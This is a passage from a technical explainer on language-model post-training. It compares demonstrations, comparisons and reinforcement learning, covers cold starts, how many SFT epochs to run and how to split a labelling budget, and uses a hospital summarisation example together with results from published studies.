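3. Options. The team asks her what else she could have written, and what the software or her habits ruled out.

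The team can then work out the bits per minute for each kind of feedback and start with the kind that gives more. In the example with eight possible summaries, the doctor had to write the best one 42 per cent of the time to give as much information as a comparison would. If a summary takes 6.5 minutes and a comparison takes 4, that threshold rises to about 51 per cent. If she compares several pairs for the same letter, at 2 minutes each, it rises to about 70 per cent. The team should begin with comparisons if she falls below the threshold. If she is above it, the team should begin with demonstrations and switch to comparisons when new summaries start to repeat what the learner knows.

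The thresholds will differ for other tasks. The doctor will also pick the wrong draft more often as training continues, because the model's drafts will improve and the two she compares will be closer in quality. The team should therefore test her comparisons again on the newer drafts.

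## Why language models start from demonstrations, and when to stop

Developers of language models collect demonstrations first mainly to avoid what researchers call a cold start, when a pretrained model almost never writes output in the form they want. Preference tuning then fails even if the comparisons are reliable, because people can compare only the drafts the model gives them. A team whose doctor compares summaries well but writes them badly has a reason to begin with comparisons, but it may still face this problem.

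### How a cold start happens

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so an output that never turns up never gets a score. Suppose the hospital wants three-sentence summaries, but its pretrained model usually just continues the letter and produces a proper summary in only one attempt out of 1,000. The chance that eight attempts at the same letter include at least one summary is

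$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^8 \approx 0.008$$

or 0.8 per cent. For nearly all letters, all eight attempts fail. Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that measures how far each attempt's score $r_i$ lies from the average of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

If every attempt scores zero, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that letter. If a few demonstrations first raised the success rate to one in ten, 57 per cent of the groups of attempts would include at least one summary.

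Comparisons of the model's own drafts have the same problem. Only about one pair in 500 contains exactly one proper summary. At 4 minutes a pair, the doctor would need about 33 hours to compare 500 pairs, and in that time she could write 300 summaries herself. Comparisons are more useful if some failures are closer to a proper summary than others. She might prefer a rambling ten-sentence summary to a continuation of the letter, and many such choices could gradually move the model towards the right form, which a demonstration shows it directly.

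The penalty for leaving the reference model adds to the difficulty. If a proper summary scores one point and everything else scores zero, the ideal policy from the derivation of DPO makes proper summaries $e^{1/\beta}$ times as probable before rescaling. A model that starts at one summary in 1,000 would end up here:

| Penalty strength β | Share of proper summaries after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
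| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

A weak penalty can therefore make a rare form common, if the model produces the form often enough during training to reach this ideal. But a form that started at one in a billion would still appear only about twice in 100,000 attempts at β = 0.1.

The problem is older than chatbots: it is why comparisons alone got nowhere in *Montezuma's Revenge* in the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues.

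### What a small share of demonstrations changes

DPO doesn't necessarily avoid a cold start, even when a team applies it to pairs of answers that people or other models wrote. These pairs put the right form in the training data, although the learner may never produce it. But because the DPO loss is only relative, training can lower it by making the rejected answer less probable, without making the chosen form likely.

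Raghavendra and colleagues tested this by running DPO directly on pretrained Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. The smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. With enough data, the larger ones got better at summarising and following instructions, but they improved only modestly at mathematics. SFT improved models of every size.

They then trained the eight-billion-parameter model on sets of 10,000 examples, of which 1,000, 100 or none were demonstrations. Using less than 10 per cent of the examples for SFT raised results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, by 15 to 20 per cent. The benefit for instruction following was more gradual. The pattern was the same with KTO, a preference-tuning method that uses separate good and bad answers instead of pairs.

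To find out what the demonstrations had changed, the researchers read 50 randomly chosen GSM8K answers and checked whether each was correct, contained any step-by-step reasoning, and followed the exact format in the instructions. The pretrained model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when told to work in steps. DPO alone produced some step-by-step reasoning but didn't teach the format. When a tenth of the budget was spent on SFT before DPO, the model followed the format and solved many more problems.

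The researchers suspected that the penalty was part of the cause, because step-by-step answers were so different from the reference model's usual output. When they weakened the penalty by lowering β in DPO on the pretrained model, its mathematics results improved slightly with both 1,000 and 10,000 examples. This fits their explanation, but such a small gain suggests that a weaker penalty is a poor substitute for demonstrations.

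A thousand demonstrations seem mainly to have taught the model to write out its reasoning, so it could use what it had learned in pretraining. They probably didn't teach it much arithmetic. If so, avoiding a cold start takes few demonstrations, and the best number beyond that minimum depends on the budget and on prices.

The same thing happens outside mathematics. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) describes a model that had to summarise a user's preferences and then update the summary. Its rewards rose steadily only when it had been through SFT first. Without SFT, it tended to add a few new preferences to the old summary instead of rewriting it, but after SFT its summaries became concise and informative. The hospital's task is more like this one than like school mathematics.

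### Models that skipped the demonstrations

The best-known exception is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained it with GRPO and without SFT. Programs checked whether its final answers were correct and whether it had put its reasoning and answer between the right markers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

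The model's starting accuracy explains much of this success. A model that solves every problem 15.6 per cent of the time would produce at least one correct answer in 93 per cent of groups of 16 attempts. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true share would be lower, but training still began with many correct answers to reinforce. The training settings also helped. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team sampled 16 answers per question and set the coefficient of the penalty for departing from a reference model at only 0.001. Every 400 steps, the team replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy, so the model never had to stay close to its original style. Over 10,400 steps, it wrote more than five million answers, which a program could check but a doctor could not.

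R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore began with SFT on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. Guo and colleagues report results at each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the first demonstrations | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
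| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 92.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |

The middle column is for a model trained on demonstrations but not yet with reinforcement learning. It followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but was worse at mathematics and science. Reinforcement learning later recovered the mathematics, though not all of the science. The final column also reflects a second round of SFT and another stage of reinforcement learning, so its results can't be attributed to the first demonstrations alone. Those demonstrations made the model's answers more useful to people, but R1-Zero had developed its reasoning without them. For a hospital, readable summaries are the whole purpose, so R1-Zero is a weak argument for skipping demonstrations.

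Other experiments suggest that how well reinforcement learning works depends on how often the starting model succeeds, whatever training it has had. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to unfinished versions of a model from different points in pretraining. It worked on very early versions, and on early ones it often matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning. On harder problems, the choice of pretraining texts affected the results more than model size did. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), by contrast, the pretrained model followed the task so poorly that nearly all its attempts scored badly, and reinforcement learning hardly converged without SFT.

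Before collecting demonstrations, a team can check for a cold start by having the pretrained model write a few hundred drafts and counting how many have the right form. If a fifth of them do, comparisons may work from the beginning.

### When more imitation makes the final model worse

Developers often train a model on the same demonstrations several times, and each pass is called an epoch. More epochs usually raise the model's score at the end of SFT, but Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that continuing until the score stops improving can produce a worse model after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks.

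Eight epochs of SFT gave better SFT scores than two, but visibly worse results after reinforcement learning. With Mistral-NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, the SFT score kept rising up to four epochs, while the final result stopped improving after two. With a Qwen3 model, SFT raised the score well above the pretrained model's but made the final result worse. Using the shortest solutions as demonstrations raised the SFT score fastest, but gave significantly lower final results than using randomly chosen ones.

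In most of their experiments, training for two epochs on half the examples worked better than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. A team that pays for each demonstration could therefore save money by buying fewer and repeating them.

A model with a higher score can be a worse starting point for GRPO. In an invented example, model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves each problem on 30 per cent of attempts. A scores higher, at 50 per cent, but all of its attempts at a given problem get the same result, so GRPO can't improve it. Of B's groups of eight attempts, 94 per cent contain both successes and failures, so B can improve on every problem.

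The measure that separates them is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them are correct, an unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the problems. At $k = 64$, A still scores 50 per cent and B scores almost 100. Kang and colleagues measured how well different scores after SFT predicted the ranking of models after reinforcement learning, when the models differed in the number of examples and epochs. A rank correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction:

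| Measure taken after SFT | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Loss on demonstrations held out of training | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The ordinary score predicted the models' ranking fairly well, but held-out loss and pass@64 predicted it much better. Held-out loss could not be compared between models trained on different sets of demonstrations, but pass@64 still predicted their ranking, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98.

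Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, looked more closely at what over-training does. They gave a four-billion-parameter model 2 or 32 epochs of SFT on mathematics and compared both versions with an undertrained one. The entropy is that of the model's next-token probabilities:

| Amount of SFT | Entropy | Accuracy on one attempt | Gain from allowing several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
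| Too little | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 points |
| Moderate (2 epochs) | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 points |
| Too much (32 epochs) | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 points |

Thirty more epochs of training raised accuracy by 0.6 points, but the model then almost always wrote the same thing. Reinforcement learning improved this model much less than it improved the moderately trained one. Liu and colleagues partly repaired such a model by averaging its parameters with those of the pretrained model and resetting the units most responsible for its overconfidence.

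### Where to stop

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, propose stopping SFT when the model's outputs are most diverse. They measure diversity by entropy and self-BLEU, which counts the phrases a model's outputs share. On mathematics benchmarks, the versions with peak diversity consistently did better after reinforcement learning than those with the best SFT scores. Their explanation is that a model can drift too far from its original range of outputs before it shows the usual signs of overfitting. They also designed a loss that adapts during training to limit this drift, which improved results further.

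Diversity is easy to measure because nobody has to judge the outputs, but choosing a model by entropy alone can mean picking one that has learned too little. In Liu and colleagues' table, the undertrained model has the highest entropy and the lowest accuracy. The moderately trained model has the highest success rate over several attempts (the sum of the last two columns), at 30.5 per cent, compared with 27.0 for the over-trained model and 23.4 for the undertrained one.

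The best number of epochs varies a lot between tasks. For models that navigate computer screens, *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) compared one to five epochs of SFT and got the highest final reward after one. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model collapsed when it started after one epoch or after 16, although the model scored higher after 16 epochs than after eight. In *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025), a partial counterexample, more SFT reduced the gain from reinforcement learning but hardly ever changed which model finished ahead.

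Held-out loss can be a poor guide to when to stop training. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained models to carry out multi-step tasks. The loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the success rate always peaked in the third epoch or later. Stopping at the lowest loss would have reduced the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. These success rates were measured before any reinforcement learning, so they don't contradict Kang and colleagues, who use loss to reject models that have both a higher loss and a lower score than another model.

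One version can also score best on a small test set by chance. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used half of the test questions to pick the most accurate saved version of each model. The chosen versions beat the final ones by 1.33 percentage points on those questions, but by only 0.05 on the other half. A hospital with 50 test letters can't conclude much from a difference of one or two letters.

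The hospital could save a copy of the model after each epoch and have each copy write eight drafts of every test letter. A program can count how many letters get at least one draft of the right length and form, and measure how much each letter's drafts overlap. The doctor would need to check only a sample for accuracy. The team should stop training on demonstrations when the count levels off, or earlier if the drafts become nearly identical. Similar drafts would also waste the doctor's time later, when she has to choose between them.

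Most of this evidence concerns reinforcement learning in which answers are automatically scored as right or wrong. Kang and colleagues leave open whether it also applies to DPO. A team that plans no further training after SFT has less reason to stop early. Some teams avoid a single stopping point by alternating SFT with reinforcement learning.

The doctor can also preserve variety through what she demonstrates. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, compared two equally sized sets of correct solutions from the same pool, one with similar sequences of reasoning steps and one with varied sequences. The varied set gave slightly lower accuracy before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it raised the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts by 16.9 percentage points on types of puzzle that the demonstrations had not covered.

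### Which judgements the demonstrations settle

Demonstrations also convey opinions, whether or not the team intends it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined whether preference tuning changes the values a model picks up during SFT. They wrote 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and put them to Llama and Qwen models of three to eight billion parameters at many points in training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. On a sample of 100, its classifications matched the researchers' 92 per cent of the time.

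SFT changed the models' stances quickly, though the creators of the two datasets used had not set out to teach a view on immigration. WildChat consists of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, and 72.3 per cent of its answers on relevant topics were neutral. Training on it raised one Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9 per cent of training. Alpaca consists of synthetic instructions and answers, and 67 per cent of its answers on these topics were supportive. Training the same model on Alpaca instead raised its probability of giving a supportive answer by 15 points and hardly raised its probability of giving a neutral one.

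The researchers then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, using two popular sets of comparisons. No stance on abortion moved by more than 13 points, which fits the researchers' description of the changes as minimal, but SimPO made answers on climate change 27 points more supportive. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style, so the comparisons contained little information about values.

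To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one side. When the preferred side was support for immigration, DPO raised support by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO did not raise it. When the preferred side was opposition, which the model had rarely expressed after SFT, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. Comparisons can therefore change a model's values, but the pairs have to differ in those values, and the result depends on the method and the model's starting point.

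The penalty strength, β, also matters, though the evidence on its effect conflicts. A smaller β let PPO change the model's stances more. The researchers report the opposite for DPO, a result that disagrees with the formula for the ideal policy and with Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics results. A team using DPO should test several values of β on its own data.

Similar evidence comes from much larger models. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models, which had gone through every stage of training. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on tests of harmful answers, needless refusals, cheating and difficult ethical choices. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other model families.

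The hospital's first summaries should already reflect the judgements that matter most, such as how frankly to state a poor prognosis. If every demonstration leaves the prognosis out, the model's later drafts probably will too, and the doctor's choices between them will affect only the wording. She would have to write or edit some drafts to include the prognosis before comparisons could teach the model to do so. Deleting the faulty demonstrations and training again may not be enough, since Google DeepMind found that filtering examples of an unwanted trait out of SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

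## Dividing a fixed budget between demonstrations and comparisons

A few hundred demonstrations may be enough to get a language model past a cold start, but the hospital's doctor has time for many more. At the speeds Wu and colleagues measured, she could write about 1,850 summaries in 200 hours, or make between 3,000 and 6,000 comparisons, depending on how many pairs she judges for each letter. Two large sets of experiments have tested different ways of dividing such a budget, and at first sight their results seem to conflict on how much the division matters.

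### Meta's change of plan

Before these experiments, developers had to rely on experience. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta's researchers changed their minds while building a chat model. Many had preferred demonstrations at first because a written answer seemed to carry more information. They started with public datasets, then found that several thousand carefully written examples worked better than millions from third parties. They stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540.

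They made this decision partly because they had compared annotators' answers with the model's own on 180 examples and found that the model's were often just as good. A model can't learn much from answers no better than its own, so they moved annotators to comparisons and eventually collected 1,418,091 of them, about 51 for every demonstration. Even if a demonstration cost twice as much as a comparison, demonstrations would have used less than 4 per cent of the labelling budget.

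The researchers give two other reasons for the change. Annotators write very differently from one another, and a model trained on their answers learns the careless ones along with the good ones. Imitation also limits the model to what the best annotators can write, whereas people can often judge answers they couldn't have written. These are plausible reasons from an experienced team, but we can't infer from them what would have happened with 10,000 or 100,000 demonstrations.

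### A thousand training runs

Raghavendra and colleagues compared splits in over 1,000 training runs, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. They allocated 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent of each budget to demonstrations and the rest to comparisons. They trained each model with SFT and then DPO, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

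With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With larger budgets, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons did better, and the best share of comparisons tended to grow with the budget. Three comparisons for every demonstration was often a good ratio. Using no demonstrations gave worse results because of the cold start. In mathematics, the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

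A poor split could be very wasteful. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with 25 per cent demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 examples with 75 per cent demonstrations. The larger set had more of both kinds, with 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, compared with 1,250 and 3,750 in the smaller set.

The mathematics runs relied on demonstrations that were not counted in their budgets. To produce answers for the comparisons, the researchers used a Llama model that they had already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, because the pretrained model was too weak at mathematics. GPT-4o then scored the answers. Even the runs that used only comparisons therefore depended on those 1,000 demonstrations, which a team starting from nothing would have to include in its budget.

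### A range of good splits

Wang and colleagues used a similar design and many of the same datasets, but asked how far a team can stray from the best split before it loses much performance. Let $r$ be the share of the budget spent on demonstrations, and let $P(N,r,B)$ be the score of a model of size $N$ trained with that share of budget $B$. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, they define the near-optimal region as

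$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(N,B) = \Big\{\, r \in [0,1] : P(N,r,B) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(N,r',B) \Big\}$$

With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the region contains every split that scores at least 90 per cent of the best split's score. If a model trained on the best split solves 70 per cent of the mathematics problems, the region contains every split whose model solves at least 63 per cent.

The researchers tested three families of models with up to 14 billion parameters, on budgets of up to 15,000 examples, using either DPO or GRPO for the second stage. In the GRPO runs, each second-stage "example" was a prompt with an automatic way to score the model's four attempts, so nobody compared answers. For most tasks, they used the same measure for training and testing. The GRPO results are therefore about dividing a budget between demonstrations and automatically scored practice.

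At a tolerance of 10 per cent, the region covered 55 to 75 per cent of the possible range on most tasks, for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B trained with DPO. These widths are averages over several budgets. The width at a single budget is the distance between the lowest and highest shares that qualified, so if 25, 50 and 75 per cent all qualified, the width was 50 per cent of the range. Testing nine shares instead of five gave similar results on the two tasks where the researchers tried it. The GRPO results followed the same pattern but fluctuated more.

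The range of near-best splits was generally wider for larger models. The best split sometimes changed with model size, especially in the Qwen2.5 family, but a split that was nearly the best for a small model was usually nearly the best for a larger one too.

### When one kind of feedback costs more

These results treat a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested several price ratios on mathematics and instruction following. To see what the ratios mean, suppose a team has 10 dollars, the cheaper kind of feedback costs a tenth of a cent, and the team spends a quarter of its money on demonstrations:

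| Price of a demonstration to price of a comparison | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 250 | 7,500 |
| 5:1 | 500 | 7,500 |
| 2:1 | 1,250 | 7,500 |
| 1:1 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 1:5 | 2,500 | 1,500 |

At most of these price ratios, additional money was better spent on comparisons after some initial SFT. Demonstrations were better only when the budget was small or they were much cheaper than comparisons. A demonstration takes the hospital's doctor between 1.6 and about 3 times as long as a comparison, which is within the range where comparisons did well.

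*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) derives a threshold for a simpler statistical problem, in which people can either supply a label or state a preference between AI outputs. If $\rho$ is the price of a label divided by the price of a preference, spending nothing on preferences is a mistake whenever

$$\rho > \frac{e_1 - e_3}{e_2 - e_3}$$

Here $e_1 - e_3$ represents the uncertainty that comes from having too few labels, and $e_2 - e_3$ is the part of it that preferences can also reduce. If preferences can reduce half of it, a team should buy some once a label costs more than twice as much as a preference. If we treat the doctor's summaries as labels, her comparisons would have to reduce about 60 per cent of this uncertainty to be worth buying when a summary costs 1.6 times as much as a comparison, but only a third of it when a summary costs three times as much.

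Wang and colleagues found that the near-optimal region generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive, up to ten times the price of a comparison. It narrowed sharply when they measured the budget in computing time, because the second stage, DPO, takes two to three times as long as SFT. On mathematics, with a tolerance of 10 per cent, the region shrank to a single split for the one-billion-parameter Llama model and a quarter of the range for the eight-billion-parameter one. Comparisons might also take longer than demonstrations in a hospital, if a doctor could dictate a summary in a minute but had to check two long drafts against the patient's records before choosing between them.

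### Finding a split with a small model

Wang and colleagues propose a three-step procedure for choosing a split:

1. Train the smallest model in the family at the full planned budget, with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the budget spent on demonstrations.
2. Choose a tolerance between 5 and 10 per cent, and find which splits are near-optimal for the small model.
3. Train the large model with the split halfway between the lowest and highest shares that qualify.

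Kang and colleagues found that a model's score after SFT can be a poor guide to its final score, so the first step has to include both training stages. Suppose the five splits, in the order above, give final scores of 40, 55, 58, 57 and 50. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, only the splits with 50 and 75 per cent demonstrations qualify, so the team would spend the midpoint, 62.5 per cent of its budget, on demonstrations. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the split with 25 per cent also qualifies, and the midpoint drops to 50 per cent.

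The researchers tested the procedure on their existing Llama and Qwen2.5 runs. The recommended split was near-optimal for the larger model in 94.3 per cent of cases at a tolerance of 5 per cent, and in 97.1 per cent at a tolerance of 10 per cent. In a separate test, they compared splits taken from a small model with simply dividing the budget in half. The table shows how often each choice was near-optimal for the larger model:

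| Task and model family | Tolerance | Split from a small model | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Instruction following, Qwen2.5 | 5% | 90% | 60% |
| Helpfulness, Llama | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 10% | 95% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Qwen2.5 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

A team that can accept a 10 per cent loss may do well enough by splitting its budget evenly. If it can accept only a 5 per cent loss, the small model is much more useful.

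Computing for all five runs of a one-billion-parameter model costs about two dollars at 10,000 examples per run, but the procedure also requires a lot of labels. If the budget is 5,000 examples, the run with only demonstrations needs 5,000 demonstrations and the run with only comparisons needs 5,000 comparisons, so the team would have to collect twice as many examples as it planned before it learned how to divide the budget. The researchers avoided this problem by using existing datasets, and they acknowledge that they didn't count the cost of the search.

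The hospital could use AI labels for the search instead. At the prices Raghavendra and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons would cost about 17 dollars. But the best split for AI labels may not be the best split for the doctor's labels.

### Whether the two studies disagree

Raghavendra and colleagues found that a poor split can waste three-quarters of a budget, while Wang and colleagues found that more than half the range of splits performs nearly as well as the best. These findings can both be true because the first group measured the loss in data and the second measured it in performance.

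Suppose a poor split scores 56 with 5,000 examples and gains two points each time the budget doubles, so it reaches 60 with 20,000. A good split reaches 60 with 5,000. The poor split needs four times as much data to match it, but at 5,000 examples its score is only 6.7 per cent lower, so it is near-optimal at a tolerance of 10 per cent. A large difference in data often makes only a small difference in performance, because each further improvement from SFT takes much more data than the last.

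Whether a small difference in performance matters depends on the task. If the best split produced accurate summaries of 95 letters out of 100, then with a tolerance of 10 per cent, a split that produced 86 would also be acceptable, even though the number of inaccurate summaries would rise from 5 to 14. The hospital would do better to base its tolerance on errors.

Budget size also explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues excluded budgets below 5,000 examples from their main analysis because the scores fluctuated and the ranking of the splits kept changing. When they included budgets from 1,000 upwards, they found the same trends, but weaker. They also agree that demonstrations should take most or all of a budget of around 1,000 examples. They found the wide region mainly at larger budgets, where different splits score more similarly.

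The two studies also measured success differently on two of the four tasks:

| Task | Raghavendra and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | How often GPT-4o preferred the summary to a reference | Overlap in wording with a reference (ROUGE-L) |
| Helpfulness | How often GPT-4o preferred the answer to a reference | Score from a reward model |
| Instruction following | Accuracy on IFEval | Accuracy on IFEval |
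| School mathematics | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on GSM8K |

ROUGE-L can miss important differences between summaries. A summary that leaves out the kidney test may lose only a few words of overlap, although any doctor would reject it.

Percentages of a reward model's score are even harder to interpret, because its zero point is arbitrary. If two splits score 2.3 and 1.8, the second is 22 per cent worse. If the reward model added ten points to every score, the second would be only 4 per cent worse and count as near-optimal. On helpfulness, Qwen2.5 7B scored about 2.0 before any training and about 2.3 with the larger budgets, so the untrained model already had about 87 per cent of the final score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the wide near-optimal region in this case may simply mean that no split helped much.

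They also point out that a percentage tolerance can make the region wider for large models just because those models score higher. Suppose the best scores are 20 for a small model and 80 for a large one, and one split scores five points below the best for both. That split is 25 per cent worse for the small model but only about 6 per cent worse for the large one, so with a tolerance of 10 per cent it counts as near-optimal only for the large model.

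To check this, the researchers repeated part of the analysis with a fixed margin in points, based on the smallest model's best score. The region still generally widened with model size in the Qwen2.5 family. In the Llama family, it widened and then narrowed for instruction following. For mathematics it narrowed, and only one split qualified for the eight-billion-parameter model. Larger models may therefore not be less sensitive to the split. The finding that good splits carry over from small models to large ones was more robust and held clearly in three of the four cases.

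Differences in training may also have contributed. The learning rate controls how much each example changes the model. Wang and colleagues used learning rates one-fifth as high as Raghavendra and colleagues did, and usually trained for one epoch instead of two. They found the same general trends when they doubled the learning rate in one check, but the doubled rate was still less than half the one in the earlier study.

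The hospital's budget is in the range where the evidence is weakest. These are some of the ways the doctor could divide her 200 hours:

| Share of time spent on demonstrations | Summaries | Comparisons at 4 minutes each | Comparisons at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,846 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 923 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 25% | 462 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| 0% | 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 |

Most of these totals are above the 1,000 examples where demonstrations alone worked best, but below the 5,000 where the wide region is well supported. Spending between a quarter and a half of the time on demonstrations fits both studies. The team doesn't have to fix the share in advance. After about 460 summaries, it could repeat Meta's check by asking a second doctor to compare some of them with the model's drafts, without knowing which is which. If the drafts are often just as good, the first doctor should move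 on to comparisons.

### Other wards and other labels

Both studies trained and tested each model on the same kind of task. Wang and colleagues say it is an open question whether their regions hold when a model is given unfamiliar material, as the hospital's model would be if it moved from cardiology letters to maternity letters.

In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 models to answer questions about DNA, RNA and proteins, and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar biology. On one DNA task, a small model's accuracy on familiar molecular pathways rose from about 68 to 90 per cent over 16 epochs of SFT. On unfamiliar pathways, it peaked at about 73 per cent after two to four epochs and fell back to 68 per cent by the 32nd. Reinforcement learning after SFT improved results on both. With a fixed budget, brief SFT and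 a larger share for reinforcement learning gave the best balance between familiar and unfamiliar material. This is a reason to give demonstrations a smaller share of the budget if the model's work will vary, although reinforcement learning here used rewards matched to the task rather than a person's comparisons.

The two studies of how to split the budget also relied partly on feedback that didn't come from people. GPT-4o wrote the mathematics demonstrations and scored the answers used for the comparisons. For helpfulness, Raghavendra and colleagues used the highest-rated answers in existing datasets as demonstrations. This kept the test of the two stages fair, but it left out the main problem with human demonstrators, who may be tired or write badly.

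Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, found that human and AI labels can affect a model very differently as the budget grows. They trained models with SFT and then DPO on pairs of answers. A human-labelled pair cost an estimated $1.30, and a synthetic pair one to two cents. Synthetic pairs brought most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars. Human-labelled pairs at first made Qwen2.5 7B worse at summarising. An AI judge preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 41 per cent of the time before training, 20 per cent after 230 pairs, 42 per cent after 6,000 and 53 per cent after 12,000. The study's two Llama and Olmo models, which could hardly summarise before training, did not get worse at first.

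The cost difference and the AI judge affect these results, and the human and synthetic pairs contained different texts. Still, the results are a reason not to use cheap AI labels to choose how to split the budget when the labeller is an expensive doctor. A few hundred human labels may also be too few to improve a model that already summarises fairly well, so the hospital should test its model against the untrained version early.

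Banerjee and colleagues followed Rafailov and colleagues' advice to run SFT on the chosen answers before DPO. This let them use each label in both stages instead of dividing their budget. The approach could suit a team whose drafts are already good, but if every draft leaves out the prognosis, the chosen ones will too. Raghavendra and colleagues avoided using the same prompts in both stages because performance had suffered when they did so in early experiments.

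Both studies of splits also used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, to make hundreds of runs practical. Wang and colleagues note that LoRA often performs about as well as full training, but the best split may still differ between the two methods.

### Spending comparisons early or late

A team that has decided how many comparisons to buy can also spread them over several rounds, improving the model between rounds. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested whether it is better to use more of them in early or late rounds. They started with a Llama 3 8B model that had already gone through SFT and one stage of DPO, and ran three more rounds of DPO. In each round, the latest model wrote eight answers to every instruction, and the method selected pairs that were hard for the model to rank. A reward model labeled the pairs in place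 of a human annotator.

All three schedules used 30,000 instructions in total. The table shows how often each final model's answers beat GPT-4's, according to two judges:

| Instructions in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Judged by the reward model | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

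Yang and colleagues recommend using more of the comparisons in the early rounds, because a better model after the first round produces better answers to compare in the next. But the two judges disagree about whether this schedule is better than an even split, and the differences are tiny. The test had only 805 questions, so chance could change a score of 13 per cent by about a point. The evidence against saving most of the comparisons for the last round is slightly stronger, since both judges ranked that schedule last.

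The researchers also assigned every comparison the same cost, although a doctor may need longer to choose between two drafts when both are nearly right. In that case, she might do better to pick one and correct it. Neither study of how to split the budget included corrections or critiques, so their results don't show how much to spend on either.

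## Corrections to the learner's own behaviour

Correcting a draft saves the hospital's doctor time only if the draft is mostly right. If it is useless, she has to write the whole summary herself, and her correction is a demonstration that took longer to produce. *HelpSteer3* did not collect edits for answers that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to improve, or for answers rated not helpful, because editors would have had to rewrite them completely.

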